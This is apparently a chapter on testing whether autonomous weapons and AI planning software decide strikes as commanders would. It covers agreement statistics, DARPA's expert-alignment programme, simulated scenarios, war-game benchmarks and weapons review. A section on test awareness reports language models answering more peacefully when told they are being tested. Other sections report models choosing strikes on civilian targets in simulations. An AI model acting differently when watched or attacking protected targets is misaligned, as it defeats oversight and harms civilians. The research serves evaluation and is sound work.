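The correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose commanders refuse 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes, and a machine approves all 1,000. The machine agrees with them in 95 per cent of cases, yet it approves every strike they refused. Its kappa is 0, because a machine that always approves would reach 95 per cent agreement whichever 50 strikes the commanders refused.

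Suppose a second machine refuses the same 50 strikes as the commanders and 50 others that they approved. Its agreement is also 95 per cent, but its kappa is about 0.64. With this machine the force would lose 50 targets, whereas the first machine would carry out 50 attacks that the commanders would have stopped. Kappa doesn't weight a wrongful approval more heavily than an unnecessary refusal, so the evaluator still needs separate counts of the two errors.

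The evaluator should also calculate kappa between the commanders before judging the machine. Suppose two commanders each refuse 50 of the 1,000 strikes, but have only 20 refusals in common. They agree on 94 per cent of cases, and their kappa is about 0.37. If the machine scores 0.37 with either of them, it agrees with that commander about as well as the other commander does. The same score would be poor if the commanders scored 0.8 with each other. These comparisons need to use the same cases, because kappa also depends on the share of cases that people refuse.

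### Aligning an algorithm with one expert

If experts disagree, engineers can build an algorithm that imitates a particular expert instead of the average. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to do this in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme covers difficult decisions that have no agreed right answer, even among trusted experts. It focuses mainly on battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first, and has since added cyber defence.

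DARPA wanted to place an algorithm's decisions within a range of expert decisions, an idea that came partly from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so engineers compare a program's line with the range of lines the radiologists drew. If it falls within that range, they consider it comparable to a human's.

The programme describes each expert by a set of attributes. In DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, an attribute is something other than competence or expertise that shapes how an expert makes a difficult decision. The most recent experiments, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four:

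- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how much someone puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have found.

Earlier experiments used other attributes, such as a preference for saving as many lives as possible. DARPA has no fixed set of attributes and is still looking for ones that predict trust in different fields.

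To build the aligned algorithm, researchers ask an expert to decide a series of short cases, estimate the expert's attributes from the answers, and give the algorithm those estimates as a target. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, which describes the company's work for the programme, a language model then rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. The baseline algorithm decides the same cases without the target.

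Suppose two patients with similar injuries are a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him. The language model rates treating the bystander first at 0.9 for merit focus, and treating the thief first at 0.1. An expert whose merit focus is 0.8 is 0.1 away from the first option and 0.7 away from the second, so the algorithm treats the bystander first. For an expert at 0.2, the distances are reversed and the algorithm treats the thief first. These numbers are invented, but *ALIGN* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a language model told to value moral desert treated the person who had tried to stop a thief before the thief.

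*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) measures accuracy as the share of cases in which the algorithm picks the option whose labelled attribute values are closest to the target. If the researchers labelled an option wrongly, or didn't measure something a human expert cares about, the algorithm may score well and still choose differently from the expert.

The alignment score is meant to compare the algorithm with the person. In the version described by Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, researchers turn each decision-maker's answers into a probability distribution, which shows how often that decision-maker expresses an attribute weakly or strongly. They compare two distributions, *P* and *Q*, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This averages them into a third distribution, *M*, and measures how far each lies from it:

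JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*)

Here *D*(*P*, *M*) is the sum, over all answers, of *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*), where *p* and *m* are the probabilities of that answer under *P* and *M*. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. If a medic favours the more deserving patient in 80 per cent of cases and an algorithm does so in 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.07. If the algorithm does so in 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.40.

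Two decision-makers can have identical distributions and still disagree about particular patients. Suppose a medic and an algorithm each favour the more deserving patient in eight of ten cases, but the exceptions are the last two cases for the medic and the first two for the algorithm. The divergence is 0, yet they disagree in four of the ten cases. An evaluator of strike decisions would therefore also need to compare them case by case.

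### Whom medics would delegate to

The programme measures success by trust. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), written by the programme's manager, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. In the original design, triage professionals would see decisions by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human without knowing which was which, and say whom they would delegate to. Hiding the source prevents them from simply favouring the human or the machine.

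Contractors produced nearly all the published results. DARPA (2023) assigned one of them, CACI, to design and run the evaluation. McVay leads CACI's evaluation team, but her co-authors include employees of Kitware, which built aligned algorithms. The results may well be right, but no group outside the programme has confirmed them yet.

The early results were mixed. Cohn, Bixler and most of their co-authors work for another contractor, SoarTech. In their first structured experiment, 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics rated decision-makers whose alignment with them varied. Alignment was not significantly linked to trust. The researchers then made the cases clearer, partly by adding scores for how badly each patient was hurt. In the next experiment, alignment predicted trust and delegation when the attribute was saving the most lives, but not when it was patients' quality of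 life after treatment.

They then devised a new way to calculate each person's profile and applied it to the same data. With the new profiles, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. This is a sensible way to find a better measure, but it is weak evidence that the measure works. Researchers who try several methods on one set of data may find one that fits by luck, so a fair test needs new participants.

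The latest results cover 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, and the four attributes listed above. McVay and colleagues report that the aligned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than the baseline on all four. When participants had to choose between an aligned and a baseline algorithm, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Participants' attribute scores also predicted their behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, such as the order in which they treated patients, which suggests that the questionnaire measured real features of how they decide.

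Alignment had much less effect on how much participants said they trusted each decision-maker. The correlation was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. The square of each correlation is about 0.05, so alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. This is compatible with the 85 per cent figure, because someone who trusts one algorithm only slightly more than another will still pick it if they have to choose.

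The 85 per cent figure matches the target that Kitware reports for the programme's second phase, up from 60 per cent in the first. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), Kitware describes the target as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. McVay and colleagues' participants chose between two algorithms, so their figure doesn't show that medics would delegate 85 per cent of the decisions they could make themselves.

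Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used DARPA's methods in trials with military medics in October 2025, and told the medics only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. The laboratory's March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gave no numerical results, but evidence may follow.

Even a strong link between alignment and trust would not show that the trusted decisions are good. In a pilot study that was also part of the programme, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*) tested 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. The participants had no expertise for the AI to match, so they may simply have liked being agreed with, and officers might trust a munition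 for the same reason.

### From triage to targeting

Cohn and colleagues tested their methods only on triage, but they expect them to work for rules of engagement, where people also decide quickly on uncertain information. An algorithm that reproduces how a commander weighs military advantage against civilian deaths still has to identify the target and the people near it. In the triage experiments, the researchers described the patients and their injuries. A munition that misidentifies a mobile crane as a launcher will apply the commander's values to the wrong object.

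Some attributes would also conflict with the law, such as giving no weight to the lives of enemy civilians. Aligning a weapon with a commander is therefore suitable only for choosing among attacks that have already passed a separate legal check. This is awkward for proportionality, because experts disagree on the judgment that the legal check requires.

Another difficulty is that commanders' priorities change with the operation. Turek argued against building one set of risk values into every algorithm because "commander's intent changes from scenario to scenario". But Cohn and colleagues treat attributes as stable traits, which people express differently as circumstances change. A profile measured in training might capture how cautious a commander is in general, but it would not include an instruction to keep an airfield working until the last transport aircraft has left. Somebody would have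 to supply that separately.

A commander at a headquarters also has advisers who may change his mind. If researchers measure his attributes by giving him cases to decide alone at a desk, the algorithm will copy the decisions he would make without advice. For a better comparison, they could record his decisions before and after his staff advise him, and test the algorithm against the later ones.

The delegation test would also leave out the people most at risk. A medic who delegates triage is responsible for the patients and wants them to live, but a commander who delegates a strike bears little of the risk to the residents of the apartment block. Nobody would ask the residents which algorithm they preferred. The enemy also has a reason to learn how the munition selects targets. If it became known that one commander's munitions never attacked near clinics, enemy crews would park their launchers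 beside clinics.

### Copying one commander's faults

An algorithm gets a high alignment score by deciding as its expert would, even when the expert is wrong. Suppose 20 commanders share 1,000 strikes equally, and one of them always forgets to ask whether people are sheltering in basements. If this matters in a tenth of cases, his omission will affect about 5 of his 50 strikes. If the force gives all its munitions his profile, it will affect about 100 of the 1,000. The alignment score won't reveal the problem, because the munitions match him perfectly.

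A human commander might start asking about basements after an assessment finds bodies in one, and so might a colleague who heard about the strike. The munitions' software would still reflect his earlier decisions until someone measured his decisions again and updated it. A panel that sees only the decisions might also miss his failure to ask about basements if the case files never mention them.

Some faults in human judgement depend on circumstances. After a week of daily attacks, the soldiers in Kunar saw a group of girls with sickles as a threat. If researchers had measured their commander's attributes that week, they might have recorded an unusually low threshold for attacking in self-defence. A munition with that profile would still apply that threshold in quieter places and months later. Measuring the same officer more than once, in different conditions, would at least show which parts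 of the profile are stable.

Comparing the munition with a range of experts, as DARPA originally proposed, offers some protection against one person's habits. But it works less well for strike decisions than for drawing the edge of an organ, where a line can fall clearly outside the area where radiologists draw theirs. A strike decision is either yes or no, so if nine officers refuse a strike and one approves it, a machine that approves is still within the range of human answers.

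A stricter method would require the munition to match the panel's unanimous decisions, and would have someone examine every case in which the munition sides with a small minority. When the panel is evenly split, either answer could be acceptable, and the evaluator would test for reason agreement instead. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, since ten officers who relied on the out-of-date database entry for the school in Minab might all have approved the strike. When a case depends on a fact such as a building's current use, the evaluator should establish that fact independently before asking anyone for a decision.

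## Testing decisions in simulated scenarios

To compare a munition's targeting decisions with those of a panel of officers, an evaluator needs cases for both to decide. Past strikes make awkward test cases because they differ in dozens of ways. If the officers approved one and refused another, the evaluator can't be sure which difference mattered. In a simulated scenario, the evaluator sets every fact and can change one while keeping the rest the same.

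### Building the cases

The launcher beside the apartment block can serve as the starting point. The evaluator lists facts that might change the decision and gives each one two values:

- The launch tubes are loaded or empty.
- The airfield is full of aircraft or empty.
- The strike would probably kill three residents or twelve.
- The launcher is green or sand-coloured, which should make no difference.

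Changing one fact at a time, as in the test for reason agreement, takes only five scenarios and is a good way to begin. But some facts matter only in combination. Raising the expected deaths from three to twelve might turn an approval into a refusal when the airfield is full, but change nothing when it is empty, because the commander would have refused anyway. To find such effects, the evaluator needs to test all 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, which statisticians call a full factorial design. Every added fact doubles the number, so ten facts would need 1,024 scenarios. Few officers would complete that many, so the evaluator would have to divide the scenarios among the panel or drop some facts.

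Scenarios in which a single fact settles the decision belong in a separate set. If a school bus is standing next to the launcher, everyone should refuse to strike, so putting the bus in half of the main scenarios would hide the effect of everything else in that half. The separate set contains strikes that the munition must refuse, which might also include a mobile crane with a launcher's outline and a launcher just outside the permitted area. Each needs a nearly identical scenario that the munition should approve, such as the same street a minute after the bus has left, so that a munition that never fires would fail the test.

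Evaluators need to repeat each case because some software, including most language models, generates its output partly at random and may give different answers to the same case. A few repeats are enough to estimate an average, but not to find a rare error. If a program wrongly attacks the launcher beside the bus one time in 50, ten repeats will miss the error about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The evaluator would need 149 repeats for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even if 300 repeats produce no wrongful attack, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent.

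An image classifier usually gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture, so repeating the picture is pointless. The evaluator should instead show the same scenario under different viewing conditions, such as new angles, worse light or dust on the lens.

### Comparing decision rules as well as totals

A decision rule is the weight each fact has in someone's choices, inferred from those choices. Two decision-makers can approve the same number of strikes while using quite different rules. In the invented results below, 20 officers each judged four versions of the launcher case, and a program judged each version 20 times.

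| Airfield | Expected deaths | Officers approving, out of 20 | Program's approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Three | 18 | 15 |
| Full | Twelve | 8 | 0 |
| Empty | Three | 4 | 15 |
| Empty | Twelve | 0 | 0 |

The officers and the program each approved 30 of the 80 strikes. To find the weight of a fact, the evaluator compares the approval rates for its two values. The officers approved 26 of 40 strikes when the airfield was full and 4 of 40 when it was empty, a difference of 55 percentage points. The program's approval rate was the same in both cases. Raising the expected deaths from three to twelve lowered the officers' approval rate by 35 points and the program's by 75. The program gives more weight to deaths than the officers do, and no weight to what the strike would achieve.

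In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) made this kind of comparison between a language model and real judges. They reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The case had four versions, which varied whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the court. The defendant's attitude has no legal bearing on the appeal. Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times.

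When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was unsympathetic, all the judges upheld the conviction and GPT-4o did so in 24 of 25 runs. A test using only that version would have shown almost no difference between them. When the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only 40 per cent of the judges did. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had in an earlier version of the study. The judges did not follow precedent to any significant degree and were harsher on the unsympathetic defendant.

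The judges' written opinions never mentioned sympathy. Officers' explanations may also leave out what influenced their decisions, so an evaluator who only asks for their reasons could record a rule they don't follow.

Only about eight judges saw each version. The judges had the full trial judgment and precedent, while GPT-4o read its own summaries because the originals were too long for it. Running one model 25 times is also more like asking one judge 25 times than asking 25 judges. Posner and Saran don't decide whether the model or the judges judged better. That question is easier for a weapon when the law makes a fact irrelevant. If officers accepted more civilian deaths in a town whose residents had jeered at their troops, the weapon should not copy them.

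### Decisions that follow from earlier decisions

A program that plans strikes for weeks works in circumstances that its earlier choices helped to create, which tests made up of separate cases don't reproduce. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, looked for changes over time by running 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each. In each crisis, one language model controlled six fictional countries in an air conflict. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per country from a list of 30, then received a summary of what had happened. Drinkall ran 30 crises with each of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

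Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five had military targets, five had "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, and five had civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. LLaMA-3.1 struck a civilian target at least once in about two-thirds of its crises, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, though only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant.

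A crisis allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so choosing actions at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, which is not enough to comply with a ban on attacking hospitals.

Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm the models tolerated. He gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed casualty figure, the average from three real attacks on that kind of target: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models moved towards kinds of target where attacks have killed more people. We can't tell from these figures how a model would respond to a casualty estimate for a particular strike, because a railway station counts as 30 whatever the time of day.

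The set-up may explain some of this. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on their list were strikes. He had no human players, so nobody knows whether officers in the same crisis would also have chosen more harmful targets as the war went on. He varied only the location of the crisis (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East), which made little difference to civilian strikes, so his results rank the models without showing their decision rules. An evaluator could combine the two methods by placing the same launcher case early in one simulated campaign and late in another, and checking whether the answer changes.

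### Scoring plans against the law

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rule compliance on cases closer to actual fighting. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine language models to write a plan for each. Three experts in military law had turned the legal principles into checklists. Three language models then applied them to the plans, and a majority vote decided whether each plan was lawful.

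| Model | Type | Legal compliance | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Commercial | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large, open | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large, open | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Large, open | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small, for field hardware | 38.5% | 0.7% |
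| Phi-3 Mini | Small, for field hardware | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small, for field hardware | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Small models matter most for weapons because a munition that loses its radio link can't use a model running in a data centre. Some small models proposed direct strikes on hospitals without noting that hospitals are protected. Engineers often compress these models further by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16. Compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and the model still took about 17 seconds per decision on a laptop, compared with the researchers' limit of five.

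An evaluator should count a model's refusals to answer separately from its decisions not to strike. GPT-5.4 Pro declined to answer the most scenarios but came second on compliance. The commercial models all declined scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model declined any from the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues describe the violence there as comparable. The effect of a refusal in a real weapon depends on what the weapon does when its software returns no answer.

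Li and colleagues also removed information to imitate the confusion of battle. Claude Opus 4.6's tactical quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 per cent of a scenario's sentences missing, and to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictory reports lowered the score more than missing information did, to 0.48 at 40 per cent. The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification when information was missing. If a scenario gave troop numbers but no longer gave the location of civilians, they often just compared the troop numbers. A scenario test for a munition should therefore include cases in which the deciding fact is missing, with "hold fire" or "ask" as the expected answer, depending on the orders.

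One scenario shows how a plan worded to comply with the law can still have unlawful effects. Rebels hold the top floors of a six-storey building, and a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands behind it, across a 30-metre courtyard. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan prohibited tank fire that might bring the building down on the hospital. It also called for snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, but according to Li and colleagues, some of those vehicles were parked in the courtyard. Exploding fuel and ammunition there could have killed people in the hospital. A checklist therefore has to cover a plan's consequences as well as its statements about the law.

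Differences of a few points between models may mean little. The three judging models, which were also among the nine models tested, each agreed with human experts between 85 and 93 per cent of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios. Judging errors of that size could explain the gap between first and second place, but hardly the gap between 92 and 31 per cent. No commanders decided the scenarios, so the scores measure compliance with the checklists rather than agreement with commanders. The checklists also treat proportionality as a fixed comparison, although experts disagree widely about how many deaths are excessive.

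### Telling the software that it is being tested

These scores are useful only if software behaves the same way in use as it does in a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) checked whether language models answer differently when told they are being tested. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country that was deciding whether to start a war. Five facts about the war were each either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to start each of the 32 possible wars from 0 to 100, ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top of the prompt and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

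The sentence lowered average willingness by 13.4 points, from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, by between 5.4 and 26.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell the most, from 26.83 to 0.06. Almost every answer it gives is then zero, so a test can no longer measure how it weighs the facts.

The sentence also changed the decision rule. Scores bunched near zero when the sentence was present, so Chupilkin measured each fact's effect in standard deviations of a model's scores. The table gives the size of the effect when a fact changed from low to high.

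| Fact | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success lost weight. The weight of civilian victims changed so little that the difference could be chance, so the result doesn't show that the sentence made the models more protective of civilians. An evaluator who recorded only the averages would have seen all 20 models become more peaceful but missed the change in their reasons.

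The experiment doesn't show that any model was trying to deceive its testers. The phrase "human values" may have worked as an instruction about what to consider, and Chupilkin notes that his design can't separate its effect from that of the word "tested". A third version, with a sentence such as "You are tested for military effectiveness", would help separate them. If willingness fell again, the cause would be the testing, and if it rose, the models were probably following the hint. The sentence used in the experiment was also unusually direct. The facts were described only as "low" or "high", so the results don't show how a model would respond to three deaths compared with twelve.

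The practical remedy is to vary the signs of a test along with the other facts in a scenario. For a language model that plans strikes, some scenarios can mention an evaluation and others can look like ordinary messages from a headquarters. An image classifier may depend on visual signs of a test range, such as clean vehicles, flat ground and no smoke, as the terrain weapon depended on gravel. Officers are also affected, because they know that nobody will die if they approve a simulated strike.

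### Experts and models on the same problems

Few of these tests include people. An early exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts played a wargame in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after learning that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team's discussion.

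The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the best match by that count, but it was also the most likely of the three to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the new weapon work fully automatically. Opening fire and gathering intelligence count equally in this measure, so a model can match the experts on most actions and differ on the ones that start a war.

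Lamparth and colleagues also varied some facts. They told half of the teams that the weapon was highly accurate and the other half that it was not, which made no significant difference to the experts' choices or to any model's. In a narrow sense this is reason agreement, but one would expect rules for a weapon to depend on how often it hits the wrong target. With only 48 teams, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Even if accuracy had no effect on either the experts' or the models' choices, that agreement would not be a reason to approve the software.

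The models were poor stand-ins for particular people. Describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the actions chosen. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to discuss the options, so they offered little of what a headquarters gains from its advisers. These findings are about old models, but in a September 2026 podcast, *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, co-author Jacquelyn Schneider was still discussing why AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026).

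Newer comparisons have produced mixed results. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), people from military academies and strategy-gaming communities scored 79.9 on a test of situational awareness, and the leading model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. Much newer models may have closed that gap.

The US Air Force has run tests that come closer to a headquarters' work, in a series of experiments called DASH in which planning software and military staff solve the same problems. In the second experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Not all of the software's plans would have worked, and its errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. According to the Air Force's own account, *Air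 Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was as accurate as the staff, and a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Such results apply only to the version tested, so the evaluator needs to repeat the test after an update.

The third experiment took place in late 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans by American, British and Canadian staff, who took about 19 minutes. This result counts against assuming that staff plans are the higher standard.

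The contest was not quite even, though. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could use them. The comparison was also between the best of several tools and the staff's overall performance. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. They covered only one of the 13 steps his team counts in developing a plan a force can carry out.

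A fairer version would include rested, experienced staff as well as stressed ones, give people and software the same facts in whatever form each handles best, and report every tool's results. Even then, a good score would not prove that the software was safe. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames can expose failures in language models but can't by themselves justify relying on them. He is concerned, for example, that when a language model also decides the results of the players' moves, its wording determines both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game.

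### From language models to weapons

Most of these studies concern decisions much broader than a single strike. Chupilkin's models decided whether to start a war, and Drinkall's ran whole countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates nuclear crises, with 30 options ranging from diplomatic de-escalation to strategic nuclear war. Many fielded weapons, by contrast, use narrow target recognition. A classifier that looks for launchers in a camera image doesn't take domestic support into account, and a language model's score can't be used to estimate the classifier's error rate.

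The findings about language models apply more directly to decision-support systems that draft plans, and to designs like the simulated checkpoint, where a language model directed drones and ground robots. If a force put a small language model in a munition, the results for compressed models would be a serious warning, but they would not predict how that model would behave, because the force would probably train it for the task.

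No public study seems to compare a fielded autonomous weapon with commanders on the same cases, though armed forces may hold classified results. None of the experiments above does so, and the six earlier benchmarks that Li and colleagues compare with their own all test language models. *Autonomy standards and ideals with military operational values* describes a DARPA programme on testing autonomous systems themselves. Its contractors are to build software that generates many variations of a military scenario, so that testers can see how well a system performs as the choices get ethically harder. The programme treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of this. It aims to lay the groundwork for a benchmark, so it doesn't yet provide a score for any weapon.

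The method does transfer, with some changes. For the munition that hunts launchers, the evaluator could run the scenarios in three stages:

1. Test recognition alone. The munition's software receives images of launchers, cranes and buses in varied surroundings, and the evaluator compares its answers with the facts.
2. Test the decision alone. The software and the officers both receive the correct identification and the same estimate of civilian deaths, and the evaluator compares their decision rules.
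3. Test everything together, from the raw images to the decision to attack or hold fire, with the people who would supervise the munition at their consoles.

If the stages were not tested separately, a munition that held fire because it mistook a launcher for a crane would seem to agree with a commander who refused to fire because of the risk to residents. A munition with no software for weighing deaths against military advantage cannot be tested at the second stage, so the evaluator should instead examine the decisions people made before launch.

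The third stage is needed for facts that the munition can't sense, such as whether aircraft are still at the airfield, so retraining the classifier wouldn't help. The evaluator can test whether the staff, on hearing that the last aircraft has left, get a recall order to the munition before it dives. In some runs, the news should arrive late or the radio link should fail.

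## Approving a weapon for use and checking it afterwards

Test results matter only if somebody can reject the weapon because of them. In the United States, a munition that searches for launchers must pass review by lawyers, senior Pentagon officials and, in each operation, a commander. They consider whether it is lawful and reliable enough to use. None of them has to check whether it would choose the same strikes as the officers it replaces, so an evaluator who wants that comparison has to add it.

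### Lawyers, senior officials and the commander

Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out the duty to take precautions, also covers new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method, and governments don't have to publish their findings. The United States never ratified the treaty, but American policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

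Lawyers reviewing a rifle can ask whether soldiers can aim it at a lawful target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a treaty bans it. The rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it, because that would be the soldier's choice. With the munition, part of the choice happens inside the weapon, so the lawyers also need engineers' tests to show how often it picks the wrong vehicle, and where. They could approve it for open country but not for towns. They are still judging only whether the munition is lawful, though. If it destroyed the only bridge to the airfield along with the launcher on it, it might break no law, even if it defeated the commander's purpose.

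The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 adds testing requirements. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other factors that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input.

Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress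 of any waiver, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

The office where Michael Horowitz worked at the Pentagon wrote the 2023 text. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the senior review as a simple checklist based on existing rules. He says it exempts non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships, and that the directive doesn't restrict research, prototypes or experiments. The gun that defends a ship against missiles would therefore be exempt, while the launcher-hunting munition would need the review before development and again before use.

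Nine years after the Pentagon created the senior review, nobody had yet put forward a weapon that required it, according to *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the research organisation CNA.

The directive's phrase about commanders' intentions comes closest to requiring testers to compare the munition's decisions with those of commanders. But testers could satisfy it by showing that the munition stays inside its assigned area and stops searching for targets at 09:00, without giving the munition and a panel of officers the same cases.

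Finally, a commander authorises the weapon's use in a particular operation. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile in airspace where jamming blocks communications. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software finds and attacks a target. Nobody can call the missile off after launch. In Horowitz's view, the commander and the operator have supplied the human judgment that the directive requires.

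The commander is also the first person in this sequence who knows the town and the day's orders. But she can't run her own trials that morning, so she depends on what earlier reviewers wrote down. Stumborg and colleagues collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents, partly to give commanders a pre-mission checklist. One group concerns whether the mission's length and area would invalidate the planners' assumptions. A commander would also benefit from a short account of where testers tried the munition, what mistakes it made, and which strikes it would have made but a panel of officers refused.

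### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers present the munition with *n* situations in which it should hold fire, and it never attacks. Its true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a weapon completes a large number of trials, *n*, without an error, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 error-free trials support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. Supporting a rate ten times lower always takes about ten times as many trials.

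A wrongful attack during the trials doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number needed:

| Wrongful attacks in the trials | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Trials needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance. If they continue until the figures look good, the bound no longer holds. If engineers repair the software after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

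Only trials in which the munition could have made a wrongful attack count towards *n*. If 270 of 300 trials showed a launcher alone in a field and 30 showed a crane or a bus, *n* is 30. If the testers see no wrongful attacks in those 30 trials, the result supports only the claim that the rate of wrongful attacks in such cases is below 10 per cent.

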